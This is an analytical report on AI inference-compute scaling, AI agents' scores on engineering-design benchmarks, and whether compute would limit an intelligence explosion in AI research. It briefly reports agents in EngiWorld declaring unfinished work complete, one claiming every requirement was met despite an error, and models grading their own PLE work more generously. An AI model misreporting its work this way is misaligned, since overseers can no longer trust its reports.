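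GPT-5 cost roughly $10 for the shorter task and $240 for the longer one, or about 25 times as much for a task 2.7 times as long. Each tenfold increase in spending therefore doubled the length of task it could do. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, nearly three times the human rate. Ord warned that the chart covered few models and that METR's prices for OpenAI's models may have been several times too high.

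Ord found a similar pattern in mathematics. He calculated that reinforcement learning raised a model's score on one benchmark by only 6 points when the model used the same number of tokens as before. Learning to reason at up to 30 times the length added another 28 points. Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast, so a high initial cost may not last.

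Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI safety, raised a different objection. An eight-hour job also costs more than a one-hour job when a person does it, so a higher cost for longer tasks does not by itself show diminishing returns. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (Greenblatt, 2026), he proposed measuring an AI's cost as a fraction of the human cost. If one model does one-hour tasks for $10 and its successor does four-hour tasks for $40, the successor uses more compute but costs the same relative to a person. If the successor needed $200, part of its longer horizon would come from spending more per hour of work. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 did not come from such extra spending, although he illustrated the argument with invented data.

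He also expected extra compute to help every model much less beyond some task length. For work that is easy to check, he guessed that eight times the compute might double the task length beyond that point. GPT-5 needed ten times the compute for a doubling, which is close to his guess.

Ord replied that the early part of METR's curves supported the distinction more strongly than Greenblatt had claimed. For some models, the horizon seemed to grow as the fifth power of compute, so an agent could double its horizon with 15% more compute. But he noted that the curves of OpenAI's newer models crossed those of its older ones, so the older ones were still cheaper for tasks of some lengths. Even where a newer model was better throughout, its lowest cost per hour could be higher. He agreed with Greenblatt that some growth in token use is harmless and some is not, but doubted that Greenblatt had found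 the right way to tell them apart.

Greenblatt answered that METR's curves show what an agent had achieved when METR cut it off, not the most it could have achieved on that budget. An agent that leaves an essential step until the end will look useless at every smaller budget. Ord accepted this point. It weakens his cost estimates for short tasks more than those for tasks near each model's limit.

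AISI has since found evidence for part of Greenblatt's argument. It took 211 of METR's software tasks and found the fewest tokens that any of 20 models had used to solve each one. This minimum rose as a power of the time a human needs for the task, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a 40-hour task would need 13 to 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. Longer tasks therefore do seem to need more work, even from the most efficient agent. AISI also gives a rough guide of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Those figures rise much more steeply than the measured exponent implies, so they are a poor basis for a token budget.

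The minimum does not show how much an agent spends near the limit of its ability, where Ord found the worst returns, so both can be right about different parts of the curve. An engineering firm therefore needs to know how close a job is to the limit of a model's ability. The cost should rise roughly with the size of the job when the job is well within that limit, but it may rise much faster near it.

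### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

A developer can often reach the same result by training a model more or by running it for longer. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated in Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023) that 10 to 100 times more inference compute could replace about a tenfold increase in training compute. Ord wrote in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that ten times more inference compute is often worth 3 to 10 times more training compute.

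Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked this on newer models with a benchmark of difficult science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million. He describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25-fold, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14.

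The difference in compute is smaller than the difference in tokens, because a model trained with less compute is usually smaller and does less arithmetic for each token. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to run a model once tends to grow with the square root of its training compute. By that rule, the smaller model needs about a third as much arithmetic per token, so generating 14 times as many tokens takes 4.6 times the inference compute. The comparison is between groups of different models, so better methods may explain some of the gap.

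Whether it is cheaper to spend more on training or more on each job depends on how many jobs the model will do. Suppose one model costs $10 million to train and $25 to run per job, and another costs $100 million to train but does equally good work for $1. The second model saves $24 per job, so it recovers the extra $90 million after 3.75 million jobs. A company that designs a few unusual bridges would do better to run the first model for longer, while one that sells design software to the whole industry might prefer to train the second.

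Inference compute can replace training compute only within limits. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens for models from every period he studied. He also compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, the larger with nine times the training compute of the smaller. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, while the smaller one gained more on some easier benchmarks. In the simplified mathematical model in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), extra attempts are a better use of compute than extra training when the task is easy enough and the judge that picks the winner is good, but their advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. Inference compute is therefore likely to be a weaker substitute for training on hard engineering work than the average figures imply.

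### Designs with an evaluator in the loop

AISI's tests mark most answers right or wrong, but an engineer with a working design usually wants to improve it. *Frontier-Eng* (Chi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 47 problems in which the aim is to improve a working design. Ten involve computing, including quantum circuits, and nine involve scheduling, stock control and similar decisions. Eight cover robots and energy systems, ten optics and communications, and ten structures, chemical reactions and other physical design.

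Each task starts with a working design and an evaluator that the agent cannot alter. In one task, the agent must charge a lithium-ion battery as fast as possible without breaking limits on voltage, temperature and damage to the cell. It starts with a constant current, writes a program that varies the current in stages, and receives simulation results. A design that breaks a hard constraint still uses up one of the agent's attempts.

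Chi and colleagues gave nine models 100 iterations on every task. At each iteration, a program called OpenEvolve chose which earlier designs to show the model. They ranked the models on each task and averaged the ranks. GPT-5.4 had the best average, 3.54, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 3.63. GPT-5.4 produced the best design on 24 tasks, counting ties, but the worst on eight, including all three in structural engineering.

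The order of the top models is not very reliable. GPT-5.4 had an average rank of 5.68 in its first run, and the researchers replaced only that model's results with those from a second run. Repeating the search evidently changed its average rank by far more than the gap between first and second place. Ranks also don't show whether a model won by a wide or tiny margin.

OpenAI's openly available GPT-OSS-120B ran for 500 iterations on all 47 tasks in a test of how progress slows. It improved every design at least once, with a median of seven improvements. The chance of an improvement at iteration t fell roughly as 1/t, and the size of the k-th improvement fell roughly as 1/k. Most improvements came in the first 30 or so iterations. The first typically came from a large change to the program's structure, and the later ones from small adjustments.

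The team also tested whether one long search beats several short ones. On ten of the tasks, it divided 256 iterations equally among independent searches and kept the best result. Scores are relative to the best result from any arrangement.

| Separate searches | Iterations in each | Relative score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 128 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 32 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.91 |

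A single search did best, because separate searches repeat some of the same work. But splitting the iterations among several searches lowers the score only slightly until each search becomes very short. If each simulation takes an hour, one search of 256 iterations lasts nearly 11 days. Eight parallel searches finish in 32 hours with a score only 3% lower, which many engineers would accept.

In software, AISI found a small advantage to splitting tokens among separate runs. At the largest budgets, using ten runs raised the success rate from 66% to 72% on TerminalBench and from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. A task counted as solved if any of the ten runs solved it, so this gain too depends on being able to identify the successful run.

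### What the two laws imply together

Chi and colleagues' two laws can be combined to estimate how much a much longer search would add. Suppose that the chance of an improvement at iteration t is exactly 1/t, and that the k-th improvement is worth exactly 1/k of the first. Over 500 iterations, those chances add up to 6.8 improvements, close to the median of seven in the experiment. After T iterations the expected number of improvements, K, is roughly the natural logarithm of T:

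K = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T ≈ ln T

The total gain, G, is the sum of the sizes of those K improvements, which follows the same pattern:

G = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K ≈ ln K + 0.58 + 1/(2K)

As K grows, the last term shrinks toward zero and only the first keeps rising. Since K is about ln T, the total gain grows like ln(ln T). The table gives the results, with gain measured in multiples of the first improvement.

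| Iterations | Expected improvements | Total gain | Compared with 100 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.61 | 73% |
| 100 | 4.6 | 2.21 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 2.58 | 117% |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 2.85 | 129% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 3.24 | 147% |

Going from 100 to 10,000 iterations takes a hundred times as much compute and increases the gain by about 30%. This return is much worse than log-linear, because each tenfold increase in iterations adds less than the one before.

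This is an idealised calculation, not a forecast for any particular design. It extends a pattern measured over 500 iterations to 20 times that length and beyond, and it assumes every search has exactly the average number of improvements. Using the full sum for K instead of ln T lowers the 29% to 26%. The result is more sensitive to the exponent in the second law, which the team fixed at −1 when it fitted the curve. The extra 9,900 iterations would add only 6% if the improvements shrank as 1/k<sup>2</sup>, and 56% if they shrank as 1/√k.

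Actual searches made their gains even earlier than the formula predicts. For a run of 100 iterations, the formula predicts that 86% of the total gain will come in the first 25. In the team's tests with OpenEvolve, the median share of the gain made by that point was 97% for Opus 4.6 and 99% for GPT-OSS-120B. Real designs also have physical limits, such as the least steel that can carry a load, whereas the logarithm of a logarithm grows indefinitely.

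### How newer models could shift the curve

The two laws come from a single model, which was far from the strongest even among the nine in the benchmark. A newer model that found improvements twice as often would find an average of 9.2 in 100 iterations, as many as the older model would find in 10,000 by the formula. A model that found improvements no more often, but made each one 29% larger, would also achieve in 100 iterations what the older model does in 10,000. A modestly better model can therefore improve results more than a hundredfold increase in inference compute, although the returns from running the new model for more iterations would still diminish.

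A better model might also raise the curve while flattening it, because an excellent first design leaves less for later iterations to improve. McFadyen and colleagues saw signs of this on TerminalBench, where newer models tended to benefit less from the chance to submit again because they solved more tasks at the first attempt.

METR's experiment on the NanoGPT speedrun gives more encouraging evidence. Two older models soon stopped making progress, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made roughly log-linear gains as spending rose into the thousands of dollars. Still, after about $10,000 of spending, Opus 4.8 had made training only about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. METR estimated from interviews with leading contributors that people needed very roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% speedup, so $10,000 of human labour would have made training about 4% faster.

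In most runs, 70% to 90% of the cost went to experiments rather than the model's own tokens. METR thought its software wasted many of these experiments, but that lower costs would probably not have raised the final speed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the test left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which may do better.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation for why agents start fast and then stall. They compare an agent to a robot that picks apples faster than a person but reaches only the lower branches. If a share λ of the possible improvements is within the agent's reach, and it finds them at rate r, then after it has spent x the share still on the tree is

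λe<sup>−rx</sup> + (1 − λ)

More spending shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. If λ is 0.4, the agent cannot find more than 40% of the improvements, however long it runs. A new model that raises λ to 0.6 lets the agent find another 20%, so extra inference compute is worth buying again until it has found those too. Cunningham (2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents broadly behave this way today, since they can usually either do a task more cheaply than a person or not do it at all.

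Repeating the 500-iteration searches with several generations of models would help show which account fits engineering design. If the apple-picking model is right, each generation should level off at a higher point. If the two laws hold for stronger models too, even the best will keep finding improvements, but more and more slowly.

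## How AI agents perform on complete engineering jobs

In Frontier-Eng, an agent improves a working design and gets a score after each change. An engineer on a complete job usually starts with a folder of drawings, schedules and emails, works out which requirements apply, and hands over files that other people will build from. Several benchmarks from late 2026 test AI agents on jobs more like this. The best agents earn about half the available marks and usually hand in a complete design that breaks a few requirements or misses its targets. On narrower tests, such as modelling mechanical parts, scores are rising very quickly.

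### From project files to a finished design

The 85 tasks in PLE cover electrical, civil, structural and mechanical engineering. Practising engineers wrote 44 of them as requests from a colleague or client. In one, the agent has to compare a cost estimate with the drainage plans, correct the quantities and prices, and write a memo giving the revised value of a bond that guarantees the work. Tasks come with an average of 61 files and as many as 207. Some of the files are out-of-date revisions, so the agent has to decide which document governs before calculating anything.

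The other 41 tasks, including the one with the ceiling above the electrical cabinets, began as engineers' briefs. AI agents assembled the files and wrote the scoring programs, and engineers then checked the tasks and made some of them harder. During this process Claude Opus 5 attempted each task, typically three times, and the task went back for changes if the average score was too high. The people who built PLE chose how hard to make it, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that AI can do half of all engineering work. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) is a much harder benchmark. It covers 11 fields, including chip design and hardware design, and the best model scores 12% overall. The differences between agents, and the ways they fail, are more informative than the overall scores.

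Han and colleagues ran 14 models on PLE, most in seven harnesses. Each agent had six hours per task and got no feedback on its score. The table lists some of the best results in order of cost.

| Model | Harness | Cost per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Code | $2.55 | 28.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Code | $8.21 | 43.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | $9.15 | 48.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenCode | $12.53 | 47.4% |
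| Claude Opus 5.5 | Pi | $13.33 | 47.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenHands | $14.82 | 49.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | $17.18 | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Codex | $35.15 | 49.3% |

In their best harnesses, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 45.2%, Claude Opus 5 42.6%, Claude Fable 5 34.9%, Grok 4.7 32.0%, GLM 5.2 25.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 14.2%. Qwen3 Coder 480B, MiniMax M2, Kimi K2 Thinking and Llama 4 Maverick all scored below 7%. The eight most expensive combinations of model and harness all used Claude models. They cost $27 to $54 a task and scored 33.8% to 49.3%, all lower than Opus 5.5 scored in Claude Code at $17.18 a task.

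Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra is too small to mean much. Opus 5.5 scored between 49.3% and 52.0% across three runs, and it also marked the 44 tasks that engineers wrote. When Gemini 4 Argon marked those tasks instead, its own score rose by 3.6 points and Opus 5.5's by only 1.3, so models seem to give their own work slightly higher marks.

Opus 5.5 did best in civil engineering, at 69.9%, and worst in mechanical engineering, at 40.5%, with electrical and structural engineering in between. These results are only loosely comparable because the mix of task types differs between disciplines. For example, all ten structural tasks came from briefs, which were the harder type.

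### Meeting every requirement at once

Opus 5.5 in Claude Code scored zero on only 11 of its 255 runs. On the tasks built from briefs, the items in its deliverables met 91% of their constraints on average, but only 41.3% of the items met every hard constraint.

The scoring formula, s = 0.4p + 0.6GO′, shows how much this lowers scores. Opus 5.5 averages 48.0% on these tasks. About 36 points come from the constraints it meets (0.4 × 91) and the other 12 from quality. If every item met all its hard constraints, with the same average quality as the items that already do, quality would contribute 28 points instead of 12, and the score would be about 65%. This estimate is rough, partly because four of the tasks have their own scoring rules. Much of the remaining shortfall would be in quality. In tasks that require the cheapest compliant design, an agent gets full marks only by matching a calculated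 lower limit on cost, which may be impossible to reach.

The chance of meeting several independent requirements is the product of the chances of meeting each one, as with the steps of a long task. An agent that meets each of ten requirements 91% of the time meets all ten 0.91<sup>10</sup>, or 39%, of the time. To meet all ten 90% of the time, its failure rate ε on each must satisfy (1 − ε)<sup>10</sup> = 0.9, which gives ε = 1.05%, about a ninth of the original 9%. The more requirements there are, the lower the failure rate on each must be.

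| Requirements | Chance of meeting all, at 91% each | Failure rate each needs for a 90% chance | Reduction from 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 1.05% | 8.6-fold |
| 30 | 6% | 0.35% | 26-fold |
| 100 | 0.008% | 0.11% | 85-fold |

The PLE tasks built from briefs have about 30 constraints on average. If all were hard and independent, only 6% of items would pass. The actual pass rate is 41.3%, which is what nine or ten hard, independent constraints would give. One reason for the difference is that some constraints are soft, such as rules about documentation.

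Real constraints also depend on one another. An agent that reads the ceiling height from an old drawing may put the trays, pipes and sprinklers all in the wrong place. Mistakes like this concentrate failures in a few designs and leave more of the others with none. Constraints can also conflict, so that meeting one makes another harder to meet, which spreads failures across more designs. If each of ten requirements fails in 9% of designs, the share of designs that meet all ten can range from 10%, if no two requirements ever fail together, to 91%, if all ten always fail together.

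Trying to improve quality makes the hard constraints more difficult to meet. The shortest route or the cheapest beam is usually right at a limit, where a small calculation error makes the design unsafe.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that, in software, ten times more training compute multiplied the time horizon by 2.8. In the simple model of independent steps, that means dividing the error rate by 2.8. At that rate, this 8.6-fold cut in errors would take roughly 120 times as much training compute, which is about three years of growth at fivefold a year. It would take less than two years if algorithms also kept improving 3.5-fold a year. Errors in physical engineering may fall faster or more slowly than errors in software.

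A checking program could produce the same improvement without further training. If it caught 88% of the agent's errors, and the agent corrected them without making new ones, failures would fall 8.6-fold.

Human engineers rarely get a complex design right at the first attempt either, which is why firms review drawings and build prototypes. In Siemens's 2026 survey, the first version of a chip went into production only 5% of the time. PLE scores the agent's submission before any reviewer comments on it, and the main results include no scores for engineers working under the same conditions.

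### Valid designs that miss their targets

*PHYSDESIGNBENCH* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 26 tasks in photonics, the engineering of devices that control light, and gives them a checker to use while they work. In one task, the agent designs a chip that separates light into four channels by wavelength, using tiny rings tuned by electrical heaters. Separating the channels better may take more power, and heat from one ring can disturb its neighbours. For a whole circuit, the evaluator may run about 50 checks, including checks on geometry, wiring and temperature.

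In 16 of the tasks, the agent chooses its own approach. In the other ten, it has to rebuild a device from the published paper that describes it. The agent can send a limited number of trial designs, called probes, to the evaluator, which reports broken rules and simulated performance. A design passes if it obeys every rule and reaches at least 95% of every performance target. It also gets a continuous score:

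S = 1 / (1 + J/c)

J is the quantity the agent should minimize, and c is a reference value, which for the rebuilt devices is the published result. A design whose J equals c scores 0.5, one whose J is half of c scores 0.67, and an invalid design scores zero.

The table shows the three best of the 11 combinations of model and harness. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol ran in Codex, and Opus 5.5 ran in Claude Code.

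| Model | Mean score, all 26 tasks | Valid designs, 16 open-ended tasks | Passes, 16 open-ended tasks | Passes, all 26 tasks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.474 | 16 | 2 | 5 | About $37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.397 | 15 | 2 | 5 | About $11 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.395 | 14 | 2 | 5 | About $5 |

The best agents rarely submit final designs that break the rules of these tasks. The evaluator found faults in 148 of GPT-6 Astra's trial designs on the open-ended tasks, about nine per task, but every final design was valid. In PLE, where agents got no feedback from an evaluator, only 41.3% of items met every hard constraint. The tasks and models differ, so feedback may explain only part of the gap. Weaker models submitted many invalid designs despite the feedback. Across all 11 combinations, 70 of the 176 final designs for open-ended tasks were invalid, and the weakest combination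 produced only two valid designs.

Every model still had difficulty meeting the performance targets. GPT-6 Astra cost about seven times as much per task as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored 20% higher, but it did not pass more tasks. Most combinations attempted each task only once, so small differences in score may be due to chance.

The team also tested whether a weaker model, GLM 5.3 Flash, would do better with four hours instead of two and a limit of 60 probes instead of 40. Its mean score on the open-ended tasks rose from 0.098 to 0.150, and its number of valid designs rose from three to six. Its score improved on four tasks and got worse on two, while ten tasks still had no valid design. Some of the gain could be chance, since the scores of a different model, Sonnet 5.5, had a standard deviation of 0.020 across repeated runs on the same tasks.

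GLM 5.3 Flash used only 13 probes per task under the smaller limit and 21 under the larger one, so it usually had probes to spare. In one run it identified a sign error and calculated the correct values, but then kept using the old code. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used nearly all of their time. More time might help them improve a valid design, but Momeni and colleagues tested the larger limit only on GLM 5.3 Flash, the weaker model.

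On the ten published devices, every final design was valid, but no model passed more than three. Momeni and colleagues had an AI review 24 of the runs that failed to beat the published result. In 21 of them, the reviewer found no mistakes in how the agent had worked, apart from breaches of instructions. If the reviewer was right, these agents mostly lacked a better design idea. A design that passes can still fail when built, because the evaluator is a simulation.

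*SIMUVERITY* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) found a similar gap between working models and good ones. Its benchmark has 101 tasks in Simulink, a program that engineers use to simulate systems such as batteries, robots and aircraft. The best agent tested, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, delivered a file in 95% of attempts and a file that ran in 86%. In 77%, the Simulink model also had the required parts and connections. But the agent's overall score was 42.9, compared with 96.0 for the reference models. On average, the six agents scored lowest on robustness across operating conditions and response to changes. An agent can easily miss such faults if it tests its model only under normal conditions.

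### Moving work between programs

An engineer may draw a part in one program, test its strength in another and prepare instructions for a cutting machine in a third. Gao and colleagues included such work in EngiWorld, a set of 1,301 tasks in 26 engineering programs, and tested seven models on 306 of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 44.7 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 38.6. Qwen3.8 Max, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 scored between 24 and 27, and Qwen3.8 Flash scored 16.7. Newer models would probably do better, since Opus 5.5 scored eight points higher than Opus 5 on PLE.

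Agents succeeded in only six of 168 runs (3.6%) on tasks that required several programs. Some programs are harder for agents than others, so each kind of task was also compared with single-program tasks in the same software. Agents' scores were 68% of their single-program scores when they had to work from drawings, 64% when they had to optimise a design, 30% when they had to choose the right software, and 11% when they had to coordinate several programs.

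Small mistakes can ruin a transfer between programs. In one run, the model lost its scale when the agent imported a drawing. In another, the agent misnamed a column in a data file, so the next program couldn't use it. An experienced engineer might notice either mistake at once, but every later step depends on getting these details right.

Agents did much better when they could choose their own software and methods. Four tasks had two versions with the same engineering target. One version required the agent to use particular programs in a particular order, and all 28 runs failed. The other let it install any software and use it in any way, and 13 of 28 runs succeeded. Gao and colleagues conclude that transfers between programs are the main obstacle. That is probably right, but the stricter version also has more ways to fail, because the evaluator checks the intermediate files as well as the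 final design. Those files matter in a real firm, where the structural engineer may need the architect's model in a particular format.

When the two best models failed, they had usually stopped too early. GPT-5.6 Sol declared the work finished in 87% of its failed runs, and Opus 5 did so in 74%. One agent cut a channel into the wrong face of a part but reported that it had met every requirement. Weaker models more often ran out of turns, especially when they worked through screenshots and mouse clicks. The turn limit accounted for 55% of failures with that interface and 36% with typed commands.

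Letting agents look at pictures of their own work didn't reliably help. On tasks without a reference drawing, it lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 48.1 to 41.5, although it raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's. A picture can show that a hole is missing, but an agent has to measure the model it built to confirm that a hole is exactly 12 mm deep.

### Faster progress on narrower tests

BenchCAD mostly tests computer-aided design (CAD), the drawing of exact three-dimensional models. Its core test has 100 cases, in which an AI rebuilds parts and assemblies from drawings or pictures, or wires circuit boards. *BenchCAD’s Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 0.835 with tools, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 0.444 in the same configuration. The score nearly doubled, and the marks lost fell by a factor of 3.4, from 0.556 to 0.165.

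Stevenson attributes the gain to better geometric reasoning and to the model's ability to inspect its work, revise it and run it again. Fable 5.1 had the same configuration, so the tools alone can't explain the difference. The tools may still have contributed, since Fable 5.2 scored 0.754 in BenchCAD's standard harness. However, BenchCAD warns against comparing scores across harnesses.

OpenAI has reported a similar jump on an earlier version of the test, though the two versions' scores are not directly comparable. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.594 and an unreleased OpenAI model scored 0.875, according to *OpenAI用GPT-6 Astra一周从零设计出可对话Codex的硬件设备* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

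These scores are much higher than those on PLE, probably in part because the problems are clearer. A drawing of a bracket gives its dimensions, and a program can compare the finished shape with them. The agent doesn't have to find which of 60 documents sets the clearance, or decide how much extra to pay for a shorter pipe. Progress on BenchCAD should help with complete jobs, since many of them require exact models, but it removes only some of the ways to fail.

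AI companies have also started to build what their models design. Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) describes a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet. Claude chose the components, laid out the circuit boards, designed the cases and wrote the software that runs on the devices. The prototypes worked without fixes to their circuits. About a year earlier, Anthropic's models could not reliably lay out a circuit board.

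OpenAI ran a similar trial with a device for talking to Codex, its coding agent. Two employees used GPT-6 Astra to design it in under a week as a side project, without editing the design directly. A contract manufacturer then took less than a month to make a small batch of prototypes. 凤凰网 reports that the design would still need several rounds of review and changes before mass production, because the model did not always account for the manufacturer's limits, part tolerances or assembly details.

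These prototypes are stronger evidence than a simulation because someone built them and they worked. But the companies chose the projects, and three or four successes are too few to estimate how often such designs would fail. Consumer gadgets are also easier to test than buildings. If a circuit board has a fault, the team can order another, but they may not discover a mistake in an electrical hall's pipework until contractors have started installing it.

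OpenAI's *Accelerating engineering for the physical world* (November 2026) reports that the company's models already help its hardware teams test ideas and work faster. The teams use them to prepare drawings, set up simulations and review designs. Their token use grew 23-fold between February and November. This shows that the engineers find the models useful, but it doesn't measure how much they produce, and they may be designing only slightly more hardware. OpenAI also reports that its models improved circuits in Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running AI models. The models worked on parts of the design within an expert team, which could check their work with the industry's usual tools.

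### What the failures show about compute

More inference compute would not have fixed most of the failures in PLE. Across all 86 combinations of model and harness, 23% of runs scored zero. Only 4.3% of these zero-scoring runs, or about 1% of all runs, ended because the agent ran out of time or hit a technical problem such as a full memory. In 70% of the zero-scoring runs, the agent handed in files that earned no marks. The best agents in EngiWorld also tended to stop by choice while their work still had errors.

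Spending more on the same model made little difference to its score. Opus 5.5 cost $12.53 per task in the OpenCode harness and $35.15 in Codex, but its scores were within two points of each other. In PhysDesignBench, moving GPT-6.1 Sol to a simpler harness cut its token use by 63% and lowered its score on open-ended tasks only from 0.393 to 0.379. Both comparisons changed the harness as well as the spending, and some harnesses waste tokens, so a larger budget could still help if the agent spent it on careful checking.

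In PLE, the best and worst of three runs by the same agent on the same task differed by 15 points on average, so running an agent several times and keeping the best result could raise scores. A firm could run Opus 5.5 three times for about $52 and keep the best design, if it could identify it. A collision check would help it choose among ceiling designs, but an engineer might have to read all three versions of a cost memo. In Claude Code alone, Opus 5.5 scored below 50% on 48 of the 85 tasks. Even if someone could pick the best of the seven harnesses for each task, it would still score below 50% on 35.

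Changing the model affects scores far more than changing the harness. In PLE, the best and worst models differed by about 50 points, while changing the harness typically moved a model's score by three. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 14.2% and Gemini 4 Argon 43.2%. It is unclear how much of such gains comes from training compute, because a new model usually has different training data and methods as well, and laboratories rarely disclose how much each contributes. Higher prices are a poor guide to compute too, since they also reflect profit margins and competition.

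Models from the same family give a slightly better comparison. On SimuVerity, Qwen3.8-Max scored 25.0 and the smaller Qwen3.8-27B scored 1.6, both in Claude Code. The larger model's designs had the required parts and connections in 54% of runs, compared with 6% for the smaller one. If the larger model had much more training compute, as flagships usually do, the gap suggests that training compute matters a great deal for engineering. But the developer may also have trained the two models differently, and Zhang and colleagues ran the smaller one in compressed form.

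The BenchCAD result is harder to explain by training compute alone. At the rate Whitfill and colleagues estimated for software, cutting errors 3.4-fold would take about 15 times as much training compute, or nearly 1.7 years of growth at fivefold a year. That seems like a large increase between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, so better data or methods probably account for much of the gain. Anthropic had worked with Diode Computers, which designs and makes circuit boards, to train its models on simple tasks such as reading a chip's data sheet and working out which other parts the chip needs.

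Developers can create many more exercises like these wherever a program can check the answers, and extra training compute is then likely to help. The details GPT-6 Astra missed in OpenAI's device are harder to teach this way, because manufacturers differ in what their factories can make and how their workers assemble parts.

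## Whether compute becomes the limit when AI does the engineering

Suppose AI could do everything that a skilled engineer does at a computer. In most fields, progress would still depend on factories and test rigs. In machine-learning engineering, the work of building and training AI models, experiments also run on computers. For example, researchers test a new training method by using it to train a model. A company that automated this work would need compute for both the AI engineers and their experiments, but no factories or test rigs. This makes the field the clearest test of whether compute becomes the limit once skilled labour is plentiful.

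### How easily labour can replace experiments

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, companies that minimise their costs will use σ% more compute per worker. The standard formula for two inputs is

effort = [aK<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1 − a)L<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

Here K is experimental compute, L is research labour (human or AI), and a is the weight on compute (between 0 and 1). When σ is 1, the formula becomes K<sup>a</sup>L<sup>1−a</sup>. Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

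Suppose experimental compute (K) and labour (L) both start at 1, with equal weights, and AI then raises L a hundredfold while K stays fixed. If σ is 2, research effort rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × √100)<sup>2</sup>, or about 30. If σ is 0.5, it rises only to 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 1.98.

| Increase in labour | Effort if σ = 2 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
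| 100-fold | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 10,000-fold | 2,550 | 100 | 2.00 |

With complements, the first tenfold increase in labour brings most of the benefit, and no amount of labour can more than double the effort.

An AI company can ease this limit by moving chips from running researchers to running experiments. Suppose σ is 0.5, the company starts with half its chips on each, and better algorithms let every chip run a hundred times as many researchers. If the company moves to 9% of its chips on researchers and the rest on experiments, effort rises 3.3-fold, compared with 1.98-fold if it keeps the even split. But without more chips, effort can't rise more than fourfold, however many researchers each chip can run.

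### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how AI companies had spent their money. By an intelligence explosion they mean explosive growth in the quality of algorithms, A, as AI improves the AI that does the research. They ask whether this could happen with a fixed stock of chips. In their model, AI can fully replace human researchers, and the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A. Algorithms improve at the rate

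dA/dt = kA<sup>1−β</sup> × effort<sup>λ</sup>

This equation has the same form as the one for algorithms in the model linking time horizons to compute. It uses the same β (how fast ideas get harder to find) and λ (how much extra effort helps), but effort now includes labour.

If σ is above 1, effort eventually grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of the algorithms is then proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>, so progress keeps speeding up if λ is larger than β. If σ is below 1, effort reaches a ceiling and the growth rate is proportional to A<sup>−β</sup>, which falls as long as ideas get harder to find. An explosion in this case would require ideas to get easier to find, but then a human team of constant size could cause one too. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

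The data are 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The relationship between these two changes gives an estimate of 2.58 for σ, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily.

A second version of the analysis replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. If research compute and the largest training runs both grow tenfold, the company can run no more of these experiments than before. The price of each experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate of σ is −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments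 would achieve nothing.

| Data and method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
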